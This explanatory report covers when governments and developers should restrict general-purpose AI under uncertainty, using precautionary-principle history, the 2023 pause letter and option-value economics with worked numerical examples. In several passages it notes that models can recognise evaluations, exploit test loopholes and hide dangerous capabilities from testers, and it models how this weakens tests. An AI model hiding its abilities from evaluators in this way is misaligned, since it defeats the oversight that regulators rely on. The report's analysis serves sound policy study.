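# When to Restrict AI: Acting Now or Waiting for Safety Evidence

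## The choice between restricting now and waiting

General-purpose AI systems are programs that write text and code, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Their abilities have grown quickly, outpacing knowledge of the harm they might do. Governments and the companies that build these systems therefore have to decide whether to restrict them while the danger is still uncertain. A precautionary restriction limits the development or deployment of AI before anyone has established the danger. The alternative is to let the work continue and restrict it only if tests or accidents show that it is dangerous. Environmental lawyers and economists worked on this kind of choice long before AI raised it, and much of the current debate uses their terms.

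The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations. AI capabilities change fast, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early "risk implementing ineffective or even harmful interventions", and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The report's summary adds that early action can entrench a measure that does not work. The report contrasts early action with waiting for *conclusive* evidence, but most real decisions fall somewhere between the two, with some evidence available and more on the way.

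### Precaution, from Rio to the pause letter

The best-known statement on acting under scientific doubt is Principle 15 of the UN Conference on Environment and Development's *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where serious or irreversible damage threatens, it says, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This is narrower than "better safe than sorry", because it applies only under those conditions and only removes one excuse for inaction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts it with a stronger formula from the 1998 Wingspread conference, which calls for precautionary measures even without full proof of cause and effect. The Wingspread formula also puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity, which is a separate dispute. According to the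 European Parliament's *The precautionary principle*, most experts do not think that precaution calls for any specific measure, such as a ban. Someone can therefore accept Principle 15 for AI and still oppose a particular restriction as not cost-effective.

In *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution*, the economist Treich (2000) distinguishes prevention, which manages a risk whose probability is stable, from precaution, a prudent, temporary decision made while knowledge is still changing. He amends the old advice to abstain when in doubt, recommending that decision-makers abstain only from the risky and final decision and take a cautious one they can revise. The OECD, in *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*, cites the European Commission's caveat that the line between prevention and precaution is hard to draw sharply, since science always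 leaves some doubt. Criminals already use AI for fraud and non-consensual intimate imagery, so rules against those uses are mostly prevention, although Bengio and colleagues note that systematic data on how common the harms are remain limited. Restrictions aimed at dangers that depend on future capabilities are precaution, because the evidence for those dangers consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

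The question reached AI policy in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The letter, which drew 31,810 signatures, quoted OpenAI's own view that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced efforts to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models, and replied that this point had come. On that measure, at least, the two sides disagreed about when to act. The Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA worked out rules for doing them safely. No AI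 pause followed, and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies, which he described as locked in a "race to the bottom". Six months after the letter, the Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) pointed to hearings in the US Congress and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, though both could have happened without the letter.

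### Two orders of events, and two meanings of "delay"

A regulator or developer who expects to learn more can either restrict AI now and relax the restrictions later if the evidence is reassuring, or allow it now and restrict it later if the evidence is not. People on both sides wait for evidence but disagree about whether to restrict the technology in the meantime.

Treich gives one example of restricting early and one of waiting. France adopted a moratorium on genetically modified crops in June 1999, and in April 2000 the European Parliament voted to allow their contained cultivation again. The new permits were limited to ten years and could be revised if research found dangers or benefits, with compulsory labelling in the meantime. Governments waited to restrict chlorofluorocarbons, the industrial gases that damage the ozone layer. Scientists knew by 1974 that chlorine at high altitude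 could destroy ozone, but governments signed the Montreal Protocol only in 1987. Treich concedes that in 1974 the probability of a catastrophe was low and that cutting emissions would probably have cost far more than the expected benefit. But he objects that this calculation leaves out how hard the damage is to undo and how much scientists were about to learn.

Each sequence works only if the second step is still possible when the evidence arrives. For AI, the clearest problem is with open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical parameters so that anyone can run a copy. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall such a model after its release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model. A later restriction would apply to the next model but would not remove existing copies. Restrictions can also be hard to reverse. The OECD reports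 a criticism that the European Commission's 2000 guidance on precaution assumes officials can easily reverse a precautionary decision when new findings come in, and ignores the stigma the technology may have acquired by then.

Writers use the word "delay" for opposite things. In the economics of irreversible projects, such as a dam in a nature reserve, it means holding back the project. Gollier and Treich (2008), in *Precautionary principle*, instead apply it to protection when they write that the prospect of scientific progress should not justify the delay of preventive measures. "We should delay until we know more" can thus be an argument for a moratorium or against one. From here on, this report uses "delay" for holding back the technology and "postpone", the verb in Principle 15, for holding back a restriction.

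### What can be restricted

The bluntest restriction is a pause, which stops an activity for a time. The 2023 letter set a minimum length for the pause. In a 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute instead called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. This prohibition has no end date, and people could argue for years about whether scientists had reached agreement.

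A cap on the rate of scaling, such as the limit on growth in computing power that OpenAI had floated, lets development continue at a slower speed. Both a cap and a pause need some way to determine which systems they cover. The Future of Life Institute suggested a threshold on the total computation used in a training run, because most researchers treated that as a good proxy for how powerful a model is. The proxy has since weakened, because Bengio and colleagues find that improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training and from extra computing power when the model is used. A threshold that counts only the initial training would miss these gains.

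Conditions on release govern how a model reaches its users, but not how it is trained. In 2025 several companies imposed such conditions on themselves, releasing new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This was precaution in the strict sense, because the companies had not shown that the danger existed. Limits on particular uses are narrower still, since they forbid one application and leave the model available for others. A treaty on autonomous weapons could set such a limit. The Future of Life Institute reports that in September 2026 ministers and UN officials called on states to begin negotiating a binding instrument that November.

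These options differ in cost and in how easily they can be undone, so "restrict now" covers a range of positions. Under the European Commission's guidance, as the OECD summarises it, possible responses even include recommending extra controls or launching a research project, and any measure should be reviewed as scientific data come in.

### What counts as evidence

Evidence about a danger consists of signals, which are observations whose probability depends on whether the danger is real. A signal is noisy if it can mislead. Four kinds of signal matter most for AI.

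Capability tests measure what a system can do when asked. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Tests of behaviour measure what a system tends to do. Evaluators might put it in a situation where breaking a rule would help it finish a task, and watch whether it breaks the rule. Controlled trials with people compare a group that has an AI system, or has read its output, with a group that has not. Experiments on persuasion work roughly like this, and in some of them AI-generated text changed beliefs as effectively as text by human writers. The fourth kind of evidence is reports of incidents. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in cyber operations, for example. Reports of such cases come closest to what regulators care about, but they arrive after the harm.

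The first two kinds are relatively quick, and developers can run them before release, but they leave the widest gap between the measurement and the harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. Benchmarks often overstate how useful a system is in practice, because real tasks are messier than test questions. Tests could also miss a dangerous capability, because it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests.

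### Probability, size and Bayes' rule

A hazard here means a possible source of serious harm from AI. Its probability is how likely it is to be real, and its size is how much harm it would do if it were. Debates about AI often fail to separate the two. A hazard with a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 100,000 people and one with a 1-in-2 chance of killing 200 both have an expected toll of 100 deaths. But the first is very unlikely to be real, while the second is as likely to be real as not. A policymaker who gives extra weight to catastrophes will also rank the first above the second.

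A piece of evidence may bear on one of these quantities but not much on the other. For example, if an AI agent can find most of the flaws in a piece of software, it is more likely that attackers can use such agents. But the damage they would do also depends on how fast defenders find and repair the same flaws, and Bengio and colleagues are uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

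Bayes' rule describes how a probability should move when evidence comes in. The probability before the evidence is the prior and the probability after it is the posterior. If H stands for "the hazard is real" and E for the evidence, then

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E).

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model can substantially help a novice build a biological weapon. A test has an 80% chance of flagging the model if it can and a 20% chance if it can't. (These numbers are invented.) The overall chance of a flag is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.26. If the test flags the model, the probability that it is hazardous rises to 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31%. If the test doesn't flag it, the probability falls to 0.02 / 0.74, or a little under 3%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, equals the original 10%, so the regulator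 cannot count on a future test to be reassuring.

A test result changes the regulator's estimate more when the test is more reliable. With error rates of 5% instead of 20%, a flag would raise the probability that the model is dangerous to about 68%. If dangerous models detect the original test and hide their ability half of the time, the test catches only 40% of them. The same clean result then lowers the probability from 10% to about 8%, instead of to under 3%.

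The prior is harder to defend than the arithmetic because there is no record of past cases from which to estimate the probability of a new kind of AI hazard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes such situations, where people know the possible outcomes but have no meaningful probabilities for them, from ordinary risk, and from ignorance, where even the list of outcomes is incomplete. Treich follows the statistician Leonard Savage in replying that a subjective 1% plays the same part in a decision as an objective 1%, and he defines uncertainty as a risk whose perceived probability will change as knowledge accumulates. This makes the calculation possible, but it does not make people agree. Two regulators can reason correctly from the same flag on the original test and still differ, with one moving from 1% to about 4% and the other from 30% to about 63%.

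Whether a regulator should wait for the test should depend on whether the result could change the decision. A regulator who would restrict the model at 31% but permit it at 3% has a use for the result, while one who would restrict it at either figure does not. Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice open until such information arrives "quasi-option value."

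## What waiting for evidence is worth

To put a figure on quasi-option value, suppose a regulator has to decide about one AI system over two periods of equal length. Allowing the system brings benefits of 10 a period, but there is an 8% chance that it carries a real hazard, which would cause harm of 100 in each period of use. Restricting it brings no benefits and no harms. Use is therefore worth 10 − 0.08 × 100 = 2 a period on average, with a 92% chance of gaining 10 and an 8% chance of losing 90. A test result arrives between the two periods, whether or not the system is in use, and both periods count equally. The numbers are hypothetical and are not based on any estimate of the danger of real systems.

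A regulator who knew only these odds would allow the system, since 2 is better than 0. The break-even point is a hazard probability of 10%, where the expected harm equals the benefit.

### What a test is worth

Take the second period by itself. Without a test, the regulator allows the system and expects 2. With a perfect test, the regulator allows it only if it is harmless and expects 0.92 × 10 = 9.2. The difference, 7.2, is the expected value of perfect information. It consists entirely of avoided losses (8% of 90). In general,

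value of perfect information = E[max U(a, θ)] − max E[U(a, θ)],

where a is the action, θ is the true state of the world (here, whether the hazard is real), U is the benefit minus the harm, E is the probability-weighted average, and "max" means choosing the best action. The two terms differ only in the order of events. In the first, the regulator learns the truth and then chooses. In the second, the regulator has to choose one action for both states.

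Real tests are noisy. If s stands for the result of the test, then

value of a noisy signal = Σ P(s) × max E[U(a, θ) given s] − max E[U(a, θ)],

with the sum running over all possible results. Suppose the test catches 70% of real hazards and raises a false alarm for 20% of harmless systems. It comes back clean 76% of the time. The probability of a hazard then drops to about 3%, and the regulator allows the system. The rest of the time it raises a flag, the probability jumps to about 23%, and the regulator restricts. Following the test yields 0.92 × 0.80 × 10 from harmless systems that pass, minus 0.08 × 0.30 × 90 from hazardous ones that slip through. That comes to 5.2, so the test is worth 3.2.

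The value of information can't be negative, since the regulator is free to ignore the result, but it can easily be zero. Suppose a worse test catches 50% of hazards and raises false alarms for 40% of harmless systems. A flag moves the probability from 8% to 9.8%, and a clean result moves it to 6.8%. Both are below the break-even point of 10%, so the regulator allows the system either way. The test is therefore worth nothing, even though the regulator learns something from it. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, add that a future observation also has no economic value if it leaves the probabilities unchanged or if the policymaker can no longer act on it.

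A fairly good test can also be worthless to someone with a firm opinion. The 70/20 test changes the second-period decision only for people whose prior lies between about 3% and 23%, so someone at 1% or 40% has no reason to wait for it.

### Quasi-option value

So far the regulator has had only one decision to make. The first-period decision affects the test's value because it can determine whether the regulator is still free to act on the result.

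Economists first worked out the value of waiting for evidence in the case of wild land. A developer can clear a tract now or later, but can't undo the clearing. If the developer waits, biologists may find out whether some plant on the tract has medical uses before the decision comes up again. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can reduce the net benefits of an activity and so justify some restriction of it. Claude Henry made a related argument that year about what he called the "irreversibility effect". Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, restate the conclusion that a decision-maker who ignores the prospect of learning more about an irreversible development "inevitably understates" the advantage of preservation. The result does not depend on risk aversion, but it holds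 only if the information can arrive without the development.

Now suppose that the regulator cannot undo a decision to allow the AI system, as when a developer has published the model's parameters. Allowing it now is worth 2 + 2 = 4, and the test result comes too late to matter. Restricting it now is worth 0 in the first period and, if the test is perfect, 9.2 in the second, so restricting is better. A regulator who ignored the test would allow the system now, because restricting it for one period and then allowing it with the odds unchanged is worth only 2.

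The quasi-option value is the gap between those two valuations of restricting now:

quasi-option value = value of restricting now, with learning − value of restricting now, without learning.

Here the quasi-option value is 9.2 − 2 = 7.2. This equals the value of perfect information in the second period, because restricting now leaves the second-period decision open. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that the two ideas are related but distinct. The quasi-option value is a *conditional* value of information, meaning what the evidence is worth if the regulator has kept the choice open. For the problem as a whole, the perfect test is worth only 5.2, because it raises the best available outcome from 4 to 9.2. Hanemann cautions that some of his conclusions need modification when development can be partial rather than all or nothing. This caution applies to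 AI, because a regulator could cap the rate of scaling instead of simply allowing or forbidding it.

To keep the choice open, the regulator gives up 2 in the first period. In this example the regulator should therefore restrict the system whenever the quasi-option value is greater than the value of one period's use. It would be smaller if the benefits were 20 a period instead of 10. Use would then be worth 12 a period on average, so allowing the system now would bring 24, against 18.4 for restricting it and following a perfect test. Arrow and Fisher made the same point about land. Fisher and Hanemann quote them as saying that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which are then "balanced against costs in the usual way".

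The evidence on how much the correction matters in practice comes from environmental cases. In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) worked through a partly hypothetical example about a wild relative of corn that grows in a remote part of Mexico. They assumed a 25% chance that preservation would produce any benefit. The expected future benefits were $3.1 billion from developing the land and about $0.8 billion from preserving it. Even so, the option value was $0.33 billion, and they concluded that nobody should develop the land unless the immediate gain exceeded that amount.

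The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica with a more modest result. Uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. The chapter also describes a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, in which the value of waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of the total amount respondents would pay. Estimates this far apart are a reason to calculate the correction for each case rather than assume it is large.

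### The Dixit-Pindyck option value

Finance has a similar idea, called option value. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared a firm's opportunity to invest with a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later. Their option value is how much better a firm can do if it can invest now or later, learning in between, than if it must invest now or never. The regulator's best result is 9.2 if it can wait and 4 if it must act now or never, so the Dixit-Pindyck option value is 5.2, compared with a quasi-option value of 7.2.

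In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) explains that the quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the decision-maker waits, while the Dixit-Pindyck value is the net value of waiting, given that the decision-maker will learn. The Dixit-Pindyck value is lower by 2 in this example because it subtracts what is lost by waiting.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two values were equivalent. He wrote out the Dixit-Pindyck value in the notation of the land problem and found that everything except the value of learning cancelled. But the other terms cancel only if waiting is the best choice with or without new information. The regulator in the example would allow the system at once if no test were coming, so the terms do not cancel in that case. Traeger credits Mensink and Requate with clarifying in 2005 that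 the two values differ.

Either value leads to the right decision if the regulator uses it with the right rule. With the quasi-option value, the regulator also needs what Traeger calls the simple option value, which is the worth of being able to allow the system later even without learning anything (here, 2). The regulator should allow the system now only if the net present value of doing so (4) exceeds the sum of the two (7.2 + 2 = 9.2). The Dixit-Pindyck rule is just to wait if the value is above zero. Traeger recommends the Dixit-Pindyck value as a plain decision rule, and the quasi-option and simple option values for showing what the decision-maker is trading off.

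The OECD prefers to define quasi-option value as the gain from waiting over the better of the two immediate commitments, which in this example is 5.2, not 7.2. Fisher and Hanemann agreed with one of their critics, A. Myrick Freeman, that quasi-option value is a result of a properly structured analysis, not an input to it. The 9.2 already includes the benefit of the test, so adding another 7.2 for "keeping options open" would count that benefit twice and overstate the case for restriction.

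Traeger's examples include discounting, which the AI example leaves out. In one of them, an investment costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Waiting to find out is better only if a unit of benefit next period is worth more than two-thirds of a unit now. The regulator with a perfect test would prefer to restrict as long as a unit next period is worth more than about 0.28 of a unit now. With the 70/20 test, it would have to be worth more than 0.625.

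### When the test is noisy

The case for restricting now weakens as the test gets worse. In the table below, the regulator still cannot undo a decision to allow the system, so allowing it now is worth 4 in every row. The last column gives the prior above which restricting now is the better choice, rather than assuming a prior of 8%.

| Test due between the periods | Value of restricting now | Quasi-option value | Restricting now wins if the prior is above |
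|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.2 | 7.2 | 5.3% |
| Catches 70%, false alarms 20% | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.3% |
| Catches 50%, false alarms 30% | 2.84 | 0.84 | 8.8% |
| None | 2 | 0 | 10% |

Restriction is still the better choice with the 70/20 test, by 5.2 to 4, but the worse one with the 50/30 test, by 2.84 to 4. The 50/30 test has some value because a flag would raise the probability of a hazard to nearly 13% and lead the regulator to restrict. But that information is worth only 0.84, less than the 2 lost by waiting for it.

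A positive quasi-option value is therefore not enough to justify waiting. According to Fisher and Hanemann, when Freeman disputed Arrow and Fisher's result, he confused the quasi-option value, which is never negative, with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. In the 50/30 test, for example, the quasi-option value is 0.84, but the net benefit from restriction is −1.16.

The last column shows that the decision depends more on the prior when the evidence is poor. If no test is coming, the regulator should restrict the system when the probability of a hazard is above 10% and allow it otherwise. A perfect test lowers that threshold to 5.3%, and the threshold rises back towards 10% as the test gets worse. The quality of the test therefore affects the first step only if the regulator's prior is between 5.3% and 10%. A regulator at 4% should allow the system even if a perfect test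 is coming, and one at 12% should restrict it even if no test is coming. These two regulators could agree about the quality of AI evaluations and still disagree about whether to restrict the system now.

Discovering that AI systems can fool a test can weaken the case for restricting them. Suppose the regulator learns that half of the hazardous systems that the 70/20 test would have caught can recognise it and hide what they can do. The test now catches only 35% of hazards. Restricting now and following the test is worth 2.68, which is less than 4, so the discovery tips the decision towards allowing the system. The system is no safer than before, but the regulator was holding it back in order to use the test, and the test turned out to be poor. A regulator who wants to restrict AI because tests are unreliable needs a different reason, most likely that the hazard is more probable than 8%. Learning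 that a system hides its abilities might well be evidence of that.

### When the regulator can undo the decision to allow

All of this assumed that use is permanent. Suppose instead that the regulator can withdraw the system after the first period without any loss, as might be roughly true of a model that runs only on its developer's own computers. Allowing it now is worth 2 in the first period. In the second, the regulator follows the perfect test and expects 9.2, for a total of 11.2. Restricting now gives 0 in the first period and the same 9.2 in the second, so allowing is better even though a perfect test is coming.

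The quality of the test does not change the gap between the two options. The totals are 7.2 and 5.2 with the 70/20 test, and 4.84 and 2.84 with the 50/30 test. The regulator can use the result equally well after either first step, so the totals differ only by the 2 from the first period. The prospect of good evidence therefore favours restriction now only where use is hard to undo. Anyone who argues for a pause because much better evaluations are a year or two off also needs to explain why the regulator could not act on those evaluations if the system were already in use.

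Fisher and Hanemann's 1986 paper on pollution control states the general rule. The prospect of learning more has some value whether or not regulators control pollution now. The correction to an ordinary cost-benefit comparison is that value with control minus that value without it, so the prospect of learning strengthens the case for control only if the information would be worth more with control.

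In most real cases, the regulator can withdraw a hazardous system, but only at a cost, for example because hospitals or businesses have come to rely on it. With a perfect test, restricting now becomes the better choice once that cost exceeds 25, or two and a half periods' worth of benefits. If the cost is above 90, the regulator would leave the system in place even after learning that the hazard is real, since continued use loses only 90. The decision to allow the system is then irreversible in practice, although withdrawal is still physically possible. Fisher and Hanemann call this economic irreversibility, as opposed to the technical kind. Their example is a steel mill on the edge of a lake. Its owners could later convert it into a non-polluting bowling alley, but building the mill is economically irreversible if no one expects that the conversion could ever pay.

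The harm has to be reversible too. In the example, the harm stops when use stops, but if a novice has already used a model to make a pathogen, withdrawing the model does not remove the pathogen. A regulator who can switch off a system but can't undo its consequences is closer to the irreversible case, whatever the licence conditions are.

Fisher and Hanemann also considered pollution that becomes irreversible only after a lag. If there is an intermediate period in which control can still work, the prospect of learning need not favour immediate control, because some of the information will arrive before the damage is irreversible. An AI regulator therefore needs to compare when good evidence is due with when dependence on the system, or the spread of copies, will make withdrawal impractical.

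### When the restriction is the hard step to undo

The same argument can favor allowing a system now. A ban can outlast its reasons if research teams disperse, the technology becomes stigmatized, or lifting the ban requires an agreement that nobody can reach. Suppose that the regulator can withdraw an allowed system freely but can never lift a restriction. Restricting now is then worth 0 in both periods, because the system stays restricted whatever the test shows. Allowing it now is worth 11.2 with a perfect test and 4 without any test, so the quasi-option value is again 7.2, but this time it favors allowing the system.

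An upcoming test can reverse a decision that would otherwise favour restriction. At a higher prior of 12%, use loses 2 a period on average, so a regulator with no test coming should restrict. With a perfect test due, the regulator should allow use, accepting an expected loss of 2 in the first period to gain an expected 0.88 × 10 = 8.8 in the second, for a total of 6.8. Restricting yields 0, so the 70/20 test also justifies allowing use, with an expected total of 1.8, but the 50/30 test does not, with a total of −1.24.

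The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, argues that regulators facing an uncertain and irreversible loss should be willing to "buy an option to maintain their own flexibility". He also observes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. For instance, if a government delays an oil project in Alaska by five years, the oil will not be available when it otherwise would have been. That loss corresponds to the 2 that the regulator forgoes in the first period, which the calculation already includes as the loss from waiting, so it does not create the mirror case by itself. The mirror case requires a restriction that the regulator cannot lift after learning that it was a mistake.

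Both steps can be hard to undo in the same situation. The OECD finds this in climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered if warming turns out to be mild, and warming continues while governments wait. The table below gives the results for all four combinations, with the original 8% prior and a perfect test.

| Step that the regulator cannot undo | Allow now | Restrict now | Better first step |
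|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11.2 | 9.2 | Allow |
| Allowing | 4 | 9.2 | Restrict |
| Restricting | 11.2 | 0 | Allow |
| Both | 4 | 0 | Allow |

In the last row, the perfect test is worth nothing because the regulator has no decision left to make when the result arrives. The regulator has to choose based on its prior alone.

A regulator can influence which row applies. A restriction that expires on a fixed date unless officials renew it is easier to undo than a permanent ban, and a licence that requires the developer to keep the model on its own servers is easier to undo than permission to publish it. Such terms don't make the hazard less likely, but they let the regulator use the test result when it comes.

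## Whether expected learning favours earlier or later restriction

In the examples so far, the regulator knew that the hazard would cause harm of 100 a period if it was real, and the test could only show whether it was real. Usually the size of the harm is unknown too. People who agree that AI will help criminals break into computer systems can disagree about whether this will cost millions or trillions. If they expect to find out, they also have to decide whether that is a reason to restrict AI earlier or later. Economists have studied the general problem since the 1970s, mostly with pollution in mind, and have found that expecting to learn more can be a reason for either.

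### When the size of a hazard matters

Suppose that using a system brings a benefit of 10 and will cause damage of either 2 or 6, with equal probability. The regulator should allow the system, whichever figure is correct. If the possible damages are instead 20 and 60, the regulator should restrict it in both cases. Learning the size of the damage is worth nothing in either example because it would not change the decision, even though 20 and 60 are far apart.

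Now suppose the sizes are 4 and 36. The average is 20, so a regulator who has to guess should restrict the system and get 0. A regulator who knew the size would allow the system if the damage was 4, for a gain of 6, and restrict it if the damage was 36. That is worth 3 on average. With D for the damage,

value of learning the size = E[max(10 − D, 0)] − max(10 − E[D], 0).

Learning how large a harm would be can improve the decision to restrict a model only if some of the possible sizes are larger than the model's benefit and others are smaller. For example, two experts might disagree about whether an epidemic would kill 100,000 people or 10 million if a model helped someone start it. Both tolls probably outweigh the benefit, since few governments would accept either for the sake of one model, so settling the disagreement would probably not change the decision. It could still matter for a different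 decision, such as how much to spend on vaccines.

### Epstein's condition

A regulator can also choose how much use to allow, for example by capping the rate of scaling. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gave a general condition for when better information in the future should raise or lower such a choice today. Let a be the amount of use allowed in the first period and b the amount in the second. A test result arrives in between and leaves the regulator with posterior probabilities p for the possible sizes of the hazard, Z. The best the regulator can then expect is

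J(a, p) = max over b of E[U(a, b, Z) given p],

where U is the total benefit net of harm, and b is limited to whatever levels are still possible after a.

Epstein calls one test more informative than another if everyone who might use the result would do at least as well with the first. A more informative test spreads the posteriors further apart, while their average stays at the prior. For example, the 70/20 test moved the regulator's probability from 8% to either 3% or 23%, and a perfect test would move it to 0% or 100%.

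The condition is on how ∂J/∂a, the gain from allowing slightly more use today, changes with p. If ∂J/∂a is concave in p (its graph bends downwards), a better future test lowers its average by spreading the posteriors. More use today is then worth less, so the regulator should allow less. If ∂J/∂a is convex, the regulator should allow more. If it is neither, the answer depends on the test, and Epstein proved that some tests favour more use today and others favour less.

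One of his examples is a planner who can pave farmland for highways now or later but can't turn highways back into farms. An extra acre left as farmland now has value in the second period only if the news makes the planner want to keep it. If the news favours highways, the planner paves the acre then and has lost nothing in that period by waiting. Its second-period value therefore never falls below zero, which makes it convex in p, so the planner should pave less now if better information is coming. This is the irreversibility effect of Arrow, Fisher and Henry again, applied to a choice of how much to pave.

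Not all of Epstein's examples fit this pattern. In one, a person decides how much to save while expecting better information about investment returns. Epstein found that the expected information makes them save more only if their relative risk aversion, a measure of how much they dislike gambles, is below 1. Above 1 they save less, and at exactly 1 the information makes no difference. Saving keeps options open, as leaving land unpaved does, which is a reason to save more when better information is on the way. But that information also makes the future look better, which is a reason to spend more today.

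De Lara (2018), in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, explains more simply that someone who expects a better test maximises the same thing as someone who doesn't, plus the value of the extra information, which can depend on the first step. If that value falls as first-period use rises, the person expecting the better test allows less use in that period. If the first step affects neither the value of the second step nor which second steps are possible, expected learning does not change the first step. This is why the quality of the test did not affect the first step when the regulator could withdraw the system freely.

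### A good that may turn out to be toxic

With many hazards, such as asbestos and greenhouse gases, the harm depends on how much exposure has built up, so use today affects later welfare directly as well as limiting later choices. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, built a model of this case. People consume an amount c₁ of a free good in the first period and c₂ in the second. A fraction d of the first amount is still toxic in the second period, when each unit of the accumulated total does damage x. Nobody knows x at the start, but research between the periods gives a signal about it. Society chooses c₁, and then c₂ after seeing the signal, to maximise

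u(c₁) + E[v(c₂ − x(d·c₁ + c₂))],

where u and v give the utility of consumption in each period. Gollier and colleagues compare two societies that begin with the same beliefs about x. One expects to learn more about x and the other doesn't. The precautionary principle, as they interpret it, would have the first society consume less of the good in the first period.

Expecting to learn more has two opposing effects on how much a society cuts back now. The first favours "learn then act". A society that will know more later can match its sacrifices to the true size of the damage, cutting back hard if the damage is large and hardly at all if it is small. That makes the future better on average, so people have less reason to give anything up now. The second effect favours "act then learn". A society that plans to respond to the evidence will consume a lot of the good after reassuring news and little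 after bad news. This makes its future more variable, as seen from the first period, and people who build up reserves against a variable future will cut back early.

The first effect depends on absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, which measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people become richer, and how much they dislike a gamble of a given size. The second depends on prudence, P = −v‴/v″, which measures how strongly people increase their saving when their future income becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues found that better information brings earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion (P > 2A).

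The condition P > 2A is easiest to see with constant relative risk aversion, where v(w) = w^(1−g)/(1−g) for total consumption w. Differentiating gives A = g/w and P = (g + 1)/w, so P is greater than 2A if g + 1 > 2g, which means g < 1. Someone with g = 1 is indifferent to a coin toss that will either double or halve their consumption. Someone with g = 0.5 takes the gamble, and someone with g = 2 refuses it.

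The table below tests the condition with parameters from a simulation by Gollier and colleagues. Other consumption is 100 in each period, and 90% of the first-period good stays toxic. The damage per unit is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.15, compared with a benefit of 1 per unit. The signal in the last column moves the probability of the lower damage from 50% to either 60% or 40%. The solutions assume that people can clean up the good later.

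| Relative risk aversion | Prudence and twice risk aversion | Best first-period use, no signal coming | Best first-period use, signal coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.5 | 1.5/w > 1/w | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| g = 1 | 2/w = 2/w | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| g = 2 | 3/w < 4/w | 2.9 | 3.2 |

The society with g = 2 is the most cautious in the table and consumes the least of the good whether or not a signal is coming, but the prospect of learning makes it consume slightly more. The condition P > 2A concerns the change that expected learning makes, so even for someone who is very risk-averse and favours strict limits on AI, the prospect of better evaluations can be a reason to loosen those limits a little.

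Nobody knows which row describes a real society. Gollier and colleagues cite estimates of g from 0.1 to 100, and g would have to be around 30 to explain the high returns on shares compared with bonds. They also note that many climate models assumed g = 1, which may be why those models found that learning had little or no effect on the best policy today.

Even P > 2A doesn't always guarantee that better information lowers first-period use. It does if the risk is small, if there are only two possible sizes of damage, or if v belongs to a family of functions that includes the one above. Gollier and colleagues proved that, outside that family, better information can raise first-period use in one situation and lower it in another. De Lara likewise concludes that only a restricted class of preferences makes people more cautious in advance of every possible signal.

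Gollier and colleagues then added irreversibility by assuming that people cannot remove the toxic stock faster than it decays, which is closer to the case of published model parameters. With g = 0.5, irreversibility strengthens the case for early prevention. The best first-period use drops from 10 to less than 2 when the signal is strong enough to move the probabilities to 70% and 30%. With g = 1, expected learning had no effect without irreversibility, but now it lowers first-period use if the signal is strong. With g = 2, the two effects conflict, and a slightly better signal can either lower or raise the best use, depending on how good the signal already is.

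For AI, the argument that we should hold back because we will soon know more therefore rests mainly on irreversibility. The purely precautionary effect would support it only for people who would accept the coin toss.

### When the cost of control is the irreversible part

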